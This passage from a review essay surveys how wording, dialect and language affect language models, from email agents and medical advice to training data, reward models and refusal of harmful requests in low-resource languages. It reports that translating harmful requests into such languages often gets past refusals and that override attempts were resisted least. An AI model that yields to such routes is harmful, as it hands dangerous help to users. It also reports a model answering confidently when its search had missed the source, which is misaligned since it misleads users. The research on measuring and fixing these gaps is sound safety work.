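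Chen and colleagues used software that analyses sentence structure to count how often the original main verb kept its position. It did so in 5% to 13% of indirect rewrites, depending on the benchmark, and in 16% to 27% of formal ones. Indirect rewrites often deleted the verb, while formal ones usually kept it but moved it into a subordinate clause. The researchers suggest that agents do worse when a request states its action less openly.

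This can't be the whole explanation. On WorkBench, the long, rambling rewrites kept the main verb in place even less often than the formal ones (14% compared with 16%), yet they lowered the score by only 1.9 points. What replaces the verb may matter more. The formal sentence above is literally a question about whether the assistant is able to forward an email, so an agent could answer yes without calling any tool. A rambling message may still contain a plain instruction somewhere in the middle.

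How Chen and colleagues produced the formal rewrites may have made this more likely. Their instructions to the rewriting model describe questions about an email and recommend openings such as "Could you please confirm" and "I wanted to check". Those openings suit EnronQA, where the user wants a fact and formal wording did no significant harm, but they can make a command sound like a request for reassurance. Some of the 12-point loss may therefore come from a few phrases and not from formal English in general. Testing formal commands without those openings, such as "Please forward the following message to Carlos", would show how much.

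### Which wording do agents handle best?

Direct commands worked best, whether or not they were well written. Polite, complete sentences lowered the WorkBench score by 12.2 points, while casual rewrites, entirely in lower case with loose punctuation and abbreviations such as "u" and "pls", lowered it by 0.4. Formal wording also lowered scores more than scrambled word order with second-language mistakes did on both agent tests. Shortened requests lost points on ToolTalk, though, which indicates that cutting a command down further is risky.

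The tests partly explain this. WorkBench's tasks are mostly commands, so every other style counts as a departure. Real users are less uniform. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) classified 2,000 English messages from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. In the 2025 sample, 28% of requests were commands, 31% were questions seeking information, and 42% were indirect. The indirect share had risen from 34% in 2023. Only 11% of the 2025 requests contained "please" or another politeness marker, down from 16%.

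Šekrst and Karlić's "indirect" category is broader than the one in the email experiment. It includes "Can you translate this song?", fragments such as "translate song", and text pasted in with no instruction. The closest match to Chen and colleagues' indirect requests is a statement such as "I need this song translated", and statements made up about a fifth of all requests in 2025. The sample also has biases. People may share the conversations that went well, many more people used ChatGPT in 2025 than in 2023, and more than half the messages came from the middle of a conversation, where "do the same for the rest" is clear. Still, Šekrst and Karlić plausibly explain the trend by suggesting that people have learned to rely on chat systems to fill in what they leave out. People with that habit may find that an email agent fills in less.

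### Finding the right document

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, and register can disrupt the search even if the language model would have understood the question. Chen and colleagues tested three search programs on EnronQA. BM25, a long-established method, ranks emails by the words they share with the question. SPLADE uses a learned weight for each word, and BGE-M3 compares numerical representations of meaning.

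Long, rambling questions lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy by 26 points when the search program was BM25, because the padding contained words that matched irrelevant emails. Of the questions for which BM25 had originally found the right email, it still succeeded on 96% of those with the least padding and 45% of those with the most. The same questions lowered accuracy by 3 points when the search program was SPLADE.

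In 237 cases where a search with SPLADE missed the right email, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a confident answer 74% of the time and told the user that the information was missing 23% of the time.

Indirect wording and dialect caused errors after the search. With SPLADE, the four dialects together lowered accuracy by 3.0 points but the rate of finding the right email by only 0.9 points. In 44 cases across all the styles, a rewrite turned a right answer into a wrong one even though the model had been given the right email. Most often the model stated something the email didn't support. In a few cases it misread the question, for example by giving a name when the user had asked for a time. Nine of the 44 were counted as failures only because the reference answer was faulty or the marking was too strict, so even the small losses on EnronQA are slightly overstated.

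Casual wording looks harmless in the table above because those results come from SPLADE. With BGE-M3, it cost GPT-5.6 Terra a significant 3.2 points.

*Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, reports much bigger effects of informal wording. It tested two search programs with nine open language models on rewritten versions of thousands of questions from four collections. In the worst combination of search program and collection, informal wording reduced how often the search found a passage containing the answer from an already low 25% to about 15%, a relative fall of 40%. On the same questions, the newer search program's rate fell from 40% to about 34%.

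The informal rewrites were also about 14 tokens longer on average. "Who is the author of Dolores Claiborne?" became "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!" This adds chatter as well as informality, whereas Chen and colleagues told their rewriting model to remove unnecessary words. Cao and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the losses, because translating questions into Afrikaans and back made them slightly shorter but caused larger losses. But translation can damage the question itself, as in one of their examples, where the ship HMS Blankney became "HMS Blankey".

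The scoring exaggerated some of the losses in the final answers too. On the collection with the 40% fall, informal wording lowered the largest Qwen model's score by 21% when a program looked for the exact reference answer in the reply, but by 4% when another language model judged whether the reply was correct. With no search step, informal wording barely changed the models' answers. So the language models could understand informal questions, and the search step caused most of the loss.

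### Patients' messages

Register matters more when the reply is medical advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered about 200 patients' messages without changing the medical facts and gave both versions to GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med. They recorded whether each model advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

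Models can give different advice when asked the same thing twice, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the changes they saw when they repeated the original message. The table shows the remaining changes, in percentage points, for advice on managing at home. An asterisk again marks a significant result.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed toward self-care | Wrongly changed toward self-care |
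|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful or dramatic language | 12.9* | 6.5* | 5.9* |
| Uncertain language | 9.8* | 3.0* | 2.3* |
| All lower case | 6.0* | 5.2* | 4.6* |
| Typing errors | 7.0* | 1.0 | 1.8* |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7% to 9% increase in suggestions that patients look after themselves, but in the study that figure is the rise in changed advice in either direction. Changes toward self-care rose by 4 to 5 points on average across all nine alterations, and wrong changes toward self-care rose by about 4. Overall accuracy on these messages did not fall, so other answers must have improved by about as much. Even so, wrongly telling a patient to stay at home is usually a worse mistake than recommending an unnecessary appointment.

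The models are old, and the smallest, Llama 3 8B, wrote the colourful and uncertain versions and also classified the advice. Wording can also be medically relevant, since a doctor might reasonably respond differently to a patient who is unsure about a symptom. However, MIT News reports follow-up work in which the same alterations did not affect clinicians' accuracy. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) similarly found that language style changed models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

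*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) tested twelve open models on 1,000 medical exam cases, which a model had retold in three voices: a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who speaks of family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. The models averaged 63.5% on the clinician's versions, 54.6% on those of the patient under financial strain, and 53.1% on those of the other patient. In one case of frontotemporal dementia, the clinician's version noted "no hallucinations" and most models got the diagnosis right. A patient's version said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and most models chose Lewy body dementia, in which patients do hallucinate.

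Singh and colleagues don't claim that register alone caused the loss. The patients' versions were also more than twice as long, often added details such as a home remedy, and were written by a model set to produce more random text. But missing facts can't be the main cause. In 84 of the financial-strain versions, the writing model pasted the complete original case after the patient's story, and accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than on the clinical versions.

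## Where in a model's training and processing does the gap arise?

Developers build a language model by collecting and filtering text, splitting it into tokens, training the model to predict the next token, and usually training it further with a reward model that scores answers. A weakness in handling dialect could arise at any of these stages. Yang looked for one at each stage, mostly in African American English, and concludes that the gap builds up across all of them.

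Yang's measurements are more reliable than that conclusion. Yang trained no models, so nearly all the findings are differences between matched texts that accompany the accuracy gap and may or may not cause it. Only the token experiment changed a suspected cause and checked whether the accuracy gap changed too.

Yang first checked whether the matched texts had the same meaning, using a model that converts texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, dialect sentences generated by rules scored above 0.98 against their originals, and tweets in African American English scored 0.92 against standard rewrites. Unrelated texts averaged 0.41. The check did not cover the reasoning problems in ReDial, which most of the later experiments use. A rewrite that dropped one technical term could also still score high.

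### How much dialect is in the training data?

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open collections of training text with a classifier that estimates how closely a document resembles African American English. The dialect's share of documents ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. Lin and colleagues estimate that the dialect has about 33 million speakers. Many of them write in standard English, so the dialect's share of web text would be lower than its share of speakers even without filtering.

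The true amount could be higher or lower, because the classifier misses documents that are mainly standard English with some dialect in them and picks up a lot of text that isn't dialect. Three speakers of African American English read samples from C4, a widely used collection of web pages. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents that the classifier rated just over 50% likely to be in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it rated most likely. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The readers thought 51% of the C4 documents with dialect features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were company advertisements imitating the dialect.

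Filtering removes much of the dialect text available for training. The makers of C4 deleted pages that contained any word on a block list. Deas and colleagues calculated that this removed about 37% of the documents classified as dialect, compared with 8% of all documents. It also changed which dialect features were common in the remaining text. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common feature before the deletions and much rarer afterwards.

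Newer filters use models to score a page's language, toxicity or quality. Of the 16 that Deas and colleagues tested, 13 were more likely to remove dialect documents than documents in mainstream English. But for this test they chose documents with a classifier score of at least 0.8, and their readers had found dialect in fewer than a third of the C4 documents in that range. Some filters may have been rejecting lists of search terms rather than dialect. Most of the filters were less likely to remove transcripts of real conversations than lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts exist online, so Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters.

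It is unclear whether this scarcity causes the accuracy gap. In Dolma, a collection of 2.5 billion documents, 0.12% comes to 3.1 million documents, which may be enough to learn the dialect's grammar even if most of them were misidentified as dialect. Neither Deas and colleagues nor Yang trained a model on more dialect text to see whether the gap shrank.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) attributes a related problem, models' negative associations with speakers of African American English, to web data. It tested ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers. Nine showed these associations when the scenario involved a neighbour, and all ten did when it involved a roommate. Shared web data is a plausible explanation, but the models also share training methods. In addition, a model can have these associations and still fully understand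 the speaker's request.

### More tokens, same gap

Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, build their vocabularies from strings that are common in their training text, so they tend to break dialect spellings into more tokens. Yang ran tweets in African American English and their standard English rewrites through the tokenisers of seven models, including GPT-5. The original tweets took about seven more tokens per hundred words than the rewrites.

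In other dialects, higher token counts don't coincide with lower accuracy. When a rule-based program converted standard English questions into Indian and Singaporean English, the converted versions took fewer tokens than the originals. Yet Pan and colleagues, using the same program on other questions, usually found larger accuracy losses in Singaporean English than in African American English.

Yang then tested the tokeniser's role by making nine small models read the ReDial problems one character at a time, which removes any difference in how the two versions are split. The models needed no retraining because their vocabularies already include single characters. If the splits caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have closed. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. Yang concludes that splitting inflates the gap without fully accounting for it,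 but these results give no evidence that it inflates the accuracy gap. The test could have missed a small effect, since the gap is only a few points.

The experiment tested only how a model splits text when it answers. All nine models were trained on text split in the usual way, and they may have learned less about dialect words because those words were split unusually. Reading by character when answering can't undo that. Testing whether training has this effect would require training a model on single characters from the start and comparing it with an ordinary one.

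### How surprising is the dialect to a model?

In its first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its error on a text, called the loss, is

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token that actually appeared, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for all *n* tokens. A more surprising text has a higher loss.

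Yang measured the loss of nine base models, which have had only this first stage of training, on both versions of the ReDial problems. Every model had a higher loss on the dialect. The gap averaged 0.56 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones), and ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across the models. Because the loss is an average of logarithms, a difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of typical probabilities:

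ln(*p*_standard / *p*_dialect) = 0.56, so *p*_standard / *p*_dialect = e^0.56 ≈ 1.75

Here *p*_standard and *p*_dialect are geometric means over the tokens, so tokens in the standard version were on average about 1.75 times as probable as those in the dialect version. A model that typically gave the right token a probability of 35% in standard English would give it 20% in the dialect.

Dialect is probably harder for models to predict because it is less familiar, but they may also have seen the standard versions of the problems in training, which would make those versions easier to predict. The problems come from public tests such as HumanEval and GSM8K, which appeared in 2021. Yang reduced this effect by giving all the functions in the programming problems the same name. The tweets are a better check because their original text is in dialect and the standard version is the rewrite. The dialect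 was still harder to predict, with a median ratio of 2.9 compared with 1.65 for ReDial, so memorised test questions can't be the main reason.

Text that is harder for a model to predict isn't necessarily harder for it to understand. When Yang deleted 15% of the characters in the standard problems, they became harder to predict than the dialect (a ratio of 2.06), but accuracy fell less than with the dialect. Loss per token is also an imperfect way to compare different kinds of writing. Text with alternating capitals, "lIkE tHiS", was slightly easier to predict than normal text, probably because it breaks into many small pieces, some of which are easy to guess.

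### What would a model learn from each version?

When a model trains on a text, it adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights. The text's gradient describes how much each weight would change and in which direction. If a model learns the same thing from two texts, their gradients should be similar. Yang computed the gradients for both versions of each ReDial problem, compressed each one to 8,192 numbers, and compared their directions using a similarity score, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

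The method comes from Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, and includes a score for how far matched pairs stand out from unrelated ones:

*z* = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / σ⁻

Here, μ⁺ is the average similarity of matched pairs, and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are the average and standard deviation of similarity for unrelated texts. If a model responds mainly to meaning, *z* should be well above zero.

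Yang instead found that standard problems were less similar to their dialect versions (average similarity 0.35) than to unrelated standard problems (0.57). With a standard deviation of 0.10, these rounded averages give a *z* of −2.2. Yang reports −2.64, probably because that figure averages separate scores for each model and kind of problem. Yang takes this to mean that the dialect version of a problem is harder for models to learn from than an unrelated standard problem.

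Yang also compared the standard problems with damaged copies of themselves.

| Compared with a standard problem | Similarity | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated standard problem | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 | −1.06 |
| Same problem, extra characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 | −1.40 |
| Same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 | −2.58 |
| Same problem in African American English | 0.35 | −2.64 |
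| Same problem, random capitals | 0.34 | −2.88 |
| Same problem, alternating capitals | 0.29 | −3.36 |

By this measure, every altered copy is less similar to its original than an unrelated problem is, including copies with one character in twenty replaced, which are still easy to recognise. This suggests that something is raising the baseline similarity between unrelated problems.

The most likely explanation is the wording that the test problems share. Yang put all the problems into one multiple-choice format. The planning problems repeat the same sentence about following the ordering constraints and label their steps the same way, and the programming problems all use the same function name. Two unrelated problems in Standard English can therefore share a lot of text. The people who rewrote the problems in dialect probably rephrased some of the repeated sentences, and misspellings and unusual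 capitalization also make those sentences less uniform.

Kazdan and colleagues' model of the gradient shows how this could produce Yang's result. They divide the gradient into a part common to all texts, a part from the meaning and a part from the surface form. They assume the surface parts of different texts are independent, which is reasonable for the varied web pages they used but not for problems written to a template. If the stock wording contributes more to the gradient than the content of any one problem, unrelated standard problems will have more similar gradients than matched pairs, whatever dialect the other version is in.

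Kazdan and colleagues found that, on those web pages, capable models had more similar gradients for a text and its translated or damaged copy than for two unrelated texts. Weaker models responded mostly to surface form. Yang's nine models are fairly small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so their size may also have contributed.

Yang's hypothesis was about matched content "after controlling for dialect", but the baseline contains only standard English. A fairer baseline would pair each standard problem with a *different* problem in dialect. If matched pairs were more alike than these mismatched pairs, the models would be detecting shared content across the two varieties.

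A low similarity between the two gradients could be an argument for training on dialect. Kazdan and colleagues treat similar gradients as a sign of redundancy, since a model learns little new from a second text that pushes its weights the same way. By that reasoning, a model learns something from a dialect version that it doesn't learn from the standard one. But random capitals also produce a different gradient, so a different gradient doesn't always mean the model is learning something useful.

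Gradient similarity also did not predict whether the models answered both versions of a problem correctly. Across 10,800 comparisons, the correlation was −0.013. Yang takes this as evidence that problem difficulty doesn't explain why the gradients diverge. There is also no evident link between that divergence and the accuracy gap.

### What do reward models prefer?

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to train the final model. If dialect distorts those scores, it could also distort what the final model learns.

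In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons in which one answer was known to be better. They then used rules to convert the questions and both answers into African American English. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the conversion, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One reward model correctly favoured a refusal when the question was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

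All 17 reward models also scored the dialect versions of answers lower than the standard versions, by between 0.44 and 1.03 standard deviations. This penalty is large, but some of it may be due to awkward text. Linguistics students who speak the dialect had rated one of the two sets of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets, the penalty largely disappeared. Nine reward models scored the dialect higher, six scored standard English higher, and two showed no clear difference. However, reward models usually score answers to a question, and these texts weren't answering one, so this result isn't decisive either.

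Even when the question was in dialect, every reward model scored replies in standard English higher. Some users may also prefer such replies. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less desirable than one that used standard English.

Yang tested ten reward models by showing each one the same ReDial problem in both varieties, followed by the same correct answer. Eight gave the two versions significantly different scores, with five favouring standard English and three favouring the dialect. Averaged over all ten, scores were higher for standard English in programming (+0.43) and for the dialect in logic (−0.08) and planning (−0.14), with no clear preference in arithmetic (+0.04). All these effects were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The preference could also change with the underlying model.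 A reward model built by the research institute Ai2 on a base version of Llama favoured standard English, while one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured the dialect.

The two studies differ partly because they measure different things. Training mainly uses a reward model to compare answers to the same question. If a question in dialect raises or lowers the scores of all the answers equally, the best answer stays the same and so does what the final model learns. The differences Yang measured may therefore have little effect on training. Mire and colleagues measured the choice between answers, which matters more, but they put the answers into dialect as well, whereas the answers a model proposes during training are nearly always in standard English. A test closer to training would pair dialect questions with standard English answers, and neither study reports how accurately reward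 models rank answers in that case.

Yang also had the reward models score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than tokens that appeared only in standard texts, such as "Calculate". But "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect, so the result probably reflects the vocabulary of exam problems more than a bias toward dialect.

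### What do the internal states contain?

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called internal states. Yang used a simple classifier to identify from these numbers which variety a problem was written in. It was at least 99% accurate, or at least 86% when the models read one character at a time. This isn't surprising, because the two versions look different on the page and a list of typical dialect words would probably separate many of them. The result shows that the internal states contain this information, but not that the model uses it when it gets an answer wrong.

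Yang also tracked how the states changed from layer to layer, using the tweets and the rule-generated sentences. The states for the two versions of a text were far apart in the first layer, became much more similar in the middle layers, and separated again near the output. Translations and misspellings showed the same pattern. In the last layer, dialect versions were closer to the standard text than 10 of the 11 other kinds of altered text were.

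Contrary to what that evidence suggests, dialect lowered accuracy more than noise did, by 3.09 points on ReDial compared with at most 1.23 for misspellings and translations. One possible reason is the looser wording of some rewrites. Another is that models may still recognise a public test question with typing errors or in French, but not after somebody has retold it in their own words. In either case, some of the 3.09 points would come from the rewriting and not from the dialect's grammar.

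*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) changes models' internal states as well as reading them. It tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, all of which tended to continue a passage of African American English in standard English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" were the strongest trigger. The researchers traced this tendency to particular layers. When they altered the activity in those layers as the models ran, without retraining them, the models produced more continuations that matched the dialect. Because only the internal activity changed, this is evidence that it causes the tendency. However, the finding concerns the dialect a model writes in, and a model that answers in standard English may have fully understood the request.

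## Does safety training carry over to languages with little training data?

Developers write and check most safety training in English, so models may refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that the training hardly covers. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding that GPT-4 refused some harmful requests in English but helped with them in low-resource languages.

### Refusal rates by language

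Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, gave Qwen2.5-14B, an open model Alibaba released in 2024, the same harmful requests in five languages. In the table, resource class rates from 0 to 5 how much training data exists for a language.

| Language | Native speakers (millions) | Resource class | Harmful requests not refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 | 5 | 4.9 |
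| Belarusian | 5.1 | 3 | 24.7 |
| Yoruba | 47 | 2 | 61.5 |
| Bashkir | 1.1 | 1 | 87.9 |
| Tajik | 8.4 | 1 | 92.0 |

The model refuses more often in languages with more training data, not in those with more speakers. Yoruba has nine times as many native speakers as Belarusian, but the model refused far less often in Yoruba. Belarusian's closeness to Russian probably also helps. Tajik is just as close to Persian, but this doesn't help, perhaps because Tajik uses Cyrillic and Persian uses Arabic script.

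The requests extend a set that Wang, Wang and colleagues used to test three smaller models in 14 languages (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025). Those models failed to refuse 57% to 83% of 572 harmful requests in Yoruba, but less than 10% in English. The amount of text is only part of the explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 29% in Korean and 25% in Japanese but 10% in Thai, although the web contains much more Japanese than Thai.

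Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the same three models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with more than 1% of the archive, 78.9% in those with 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in those with less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In this last group, Gemma 2 9B refused 70.3% and Qwen2.5 7B only 28.8%, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the language.

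These are small models from 2024. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports that a somewhat newer and larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, complied with 28% of harmful requests in five Indian languages and 7% in English. That gap is much narrower than the gap for Tajik. But Hindi and Bengali have far more text online than Tajik, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are safer in the languages with the least text online.

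### What "not refused" includes

Ivanova calls every reply that isn't a refusal "compliance", even if it rambles, changes the subject or makes no sense, so a compliant reply may give no harmful help. In Belarusian, the model complied with about 24% of the requests, but only 16% counted as successful attacks, so about a third of the compliant replies were apparently harmless. That share may well be higher in Bashkir and Tajik, which the model probably handles worse.

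Translation adds to the uncertainty. Google's translation software produced the translations. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of the three languages added to the set, checked them using Russian, Turkish and Persian. The check was weakest for Bashkir. If a mistranslation removed the harmful part of a request, answering it was not a safety failure.

When a study counts harmful answers rather than missing refusals, a model can look safer in a language it understands poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which gave harmful answers to 64.3% of requests in English and 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. But when asked to summarise the harmful goal of each request in English, the models succeeded with 99.2% of the English requests and only 10.0% to 48.4% of the others, depending on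 the language.

When the models understood a request, the rate of harmful answers was about the same in the lower-resource languages (71.0%) as in English (67.9%). When they didn't, it fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the lower-resource languages, so the models seemed safer in those languages mainly because they understood less. However, over half of their answers to requests they had supposedly not understood were still harmful, so the summarising task probably understates how much they understood.

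An audit of 200 harmless replies in Chinese and Hindi found that 40% were real refusals. Another 51.5% deflected the request because of its language or failed to produce a proper answer. Such replies would count as missing refusals in Ivanova's test, though they were harmless. A useful test therefore has to separate refusals, harmful answers and failed answers.

Models sometimes comply fluently with harmful requests in languages with little training data. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers read the output of four small models in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Much of it was repetitive, switched language or, in Amharic, broke down into corrupted script. But one model, Mistral, answered a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. An incoherent reply may protect the public by accident, but that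 protection would disappear if the model's Swahili improved and its safety training did not.

### Official and company tests

Government bodies found much smaller gaps when people judged the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They used about 700 English prompts and their translations into nine languages, including Swahili and Telugu, though some languages had only part of the set. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions.

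Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 stayed within about 10% to 15% of their English results in every language. Protection was weakest against attempts to override instructions. In several languages, including Telugu and Swahili, models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

This result is compatible with Ivanova's because the tests measured different things. The institutes counted a reply as acceptable if it was safe and relevant, whether or not it was a refusal, and some of their prompts were harmless. They also tested no language with as little data as Bashkir or Tajik. The gap of 10% to 15% is the better guide to how these two models serve speakers of fairly well-covered languages, but it is weak evidence about Bashkir.

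Human judges matter here because most of the other studies use software to recognise refusals. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that automated and human judgments in the joint test differed most in Japanese and Telugu. Register may be part of the reason. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Persian tended to avoid a direct "no", which would be impolite, so software that looks for blunt refusals could miss them.

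The institutes later tested agents for fraud, cybersecurity threats and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), they used two automated judges instead of one and collected more detailed notes on output quality.

Anthropic lists multilingual work among the capabilities it tested in Claude Opus 5. A model that does well at such work may still refuse inconsistently, since Qwen3 evidently understood many of the Indian-language requests it should have declined.

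*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including recent commercial ones, on 768 requests in eight languages, among them Hindi and Swahili. Most of the requests were for help gaining power or reducing someone else's, such as by winning a promotion that would displace a superior. For each type of request, refusal rates averaged over the models differed by at most 5 percentage points across the eight languages.

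Refusals varied more by language within each model than in the average across models. The odds ratio between a model's most and least refused languages was typically 1.5 to 2 times what chance would produce. The most refused languages differed from model to model, so these differences largely cancelled out in the average. They still affect users, who deal with one model at a time.

The requests also involved no illegal or harmful means, so they test caution about borderline matters more than refusal of serious harm. Martorell and colleagues counted replies that failed to engage with the request as refusals, while Ivanova counted them as compliance. Poor Swahili would therefore make a model look more cautious in *PowerBench* and less safe in Ivanova's test. Martorell and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding two models whose Swahili output was unusable, but they acknowledge that some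 of the remaining refusals may reflect limited competence.

### Failing to detect harm, or failing to act on it?

A model might answer a harmful request because it fails to detect the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the answer alone, so they compare the model's internal states as it processes harmful and harmless requests.

Wang and colleagues argue that models separate the two kinds of request poorly in many languages. They use a silhouette score, which for each request is

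silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is its average distance from requests of its own kind and *b* its average distance from requests of the other kind. The average is near 1 if harmful and harmless requests form two tight, distant groups, and near 0 if the groups overlap.

Ivanova's scores for Qwen2.5-14B fit this explanation well. They are 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir, and the languages rank in almost the same order by how often the model refuses. But Ivanova took all the scores from layer 30, while the Bashkir states most resembled the English refusal signal at about layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik states at about layers 20 to 25. The scores may therefore understate what the model detects in those two languages.

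Wang and colleagues' scores fit their explanation less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba scores 0.32 and German 0.22, so harmful and harmless requests look better separated in Yoruba. Yet the model failed to refuse 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Qwen2.5 7B shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues say that Yoruba's harmful requests form a compact but poorly separated group, which raises the score, but if so, the score is a poor test of separation.

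Aziz and colleagues measured detection differently. They averaged the internal states for harmful requests and for harmless ones in ten well-covered languages, and took the direction from the harmless average to the harmful one:

*v* = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

A new request's harmfulness score, *s* = *h* · *v*, measures how far the model's internal state *h* lies along that direction *v*. In most languages, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the worst low-resource results were far above the 50% expected by chance. The models often failed to refuse harmful requests even where this ranking was good.

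A model can rate harmful requests as more harmful than harmless ones and still refuse too few of them. Suppose it gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses those that score above 10. In English, harmful requests average 15 and harmless ones 5, so the model refuses most of the harmful ones. In Khmer, the averages are 9 and 1. The two groups are nearly as far apart, but most harmful requests score below 10, so the model answers them. Aziz and colleagues found this kind of downward shift for low-resource languages in all three models they studied.

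Strengthening the harmfulness signal inside the models while they ran increased refusals in many low-resource cases. These languages needed a larger boost than well-covered ones, and the models still did not refuse some requests. This is stronger evidence than the ranking alone because it shows that the signal affects what the models do.

The signal may still partly reflect a request's subject rather than its harm. The harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, so the two sets differ in subject as well as harm. A model could detect that a Khmer request mentions weapons without identifying what the user wants. That would also explain how small models can detect harm in requests whose goals they can't summarise.

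Kompella and Mahajan avoid much of this problem by pairing each harmful request with a similar harmless one. They tested Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages, on 100 such pairs in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle layers, the directions from harmless to harmful were almost the same in every language. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages.

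The internal change that accompanied an actual refusal came later and was almost unrelated to the harm direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10 in every layer. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model detects harm in all six languages but loses the signal somewhere between detection and refusal.

But those two directions were just as unrelated in English, so their separation can't explain why English works better, though two other findings might. The harm signal was stronger in English, with a length of 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and a classifier could read it about 7 percentage points more accurately. The languages also differed in their use of experts, the 128 specialised parts of Sarvam-30B, a few of which process each token. Of the ten experts most associated with harm in English, five to seven were also in the top ten for each Indian language in the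 middle layers, but at most two were in the last layer. Refusal may therefore depend on parts of the model that English safety training reached and that the Indian languages use less.

Kompella and Mahajan also strengthened the harm signal at every step of the model's answer. This turned 65% of the harmful answers they tested in the Indian languages into refusals and made the model refuse 4% of harmless requests. A random signal of the same strength changed only about 13%. The result supports the view that the model detects harm but fails to act on it, but it is equally consistent with the original signal being present but too weak.

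Different models and languages explain some of the disagreement. Sarvam-30B's developers built it for Indian languages, so it probably understands Tamil better than Qwen2.5-14B understands Bashkir, which makes a failure to detect harm more plausible for Bashkir. But Aziz and colleagues used a smaller model from the same family as Ivanova's, with the same set of requests, and still reached a conclusion close to Kompella and Mahajan's.

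The results of Oppong and colleagues make the choice of method look more important. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests reappeared in each African language, using

share retained = (*r*_English · *r*_language) / (*r*_English · *r*_English)

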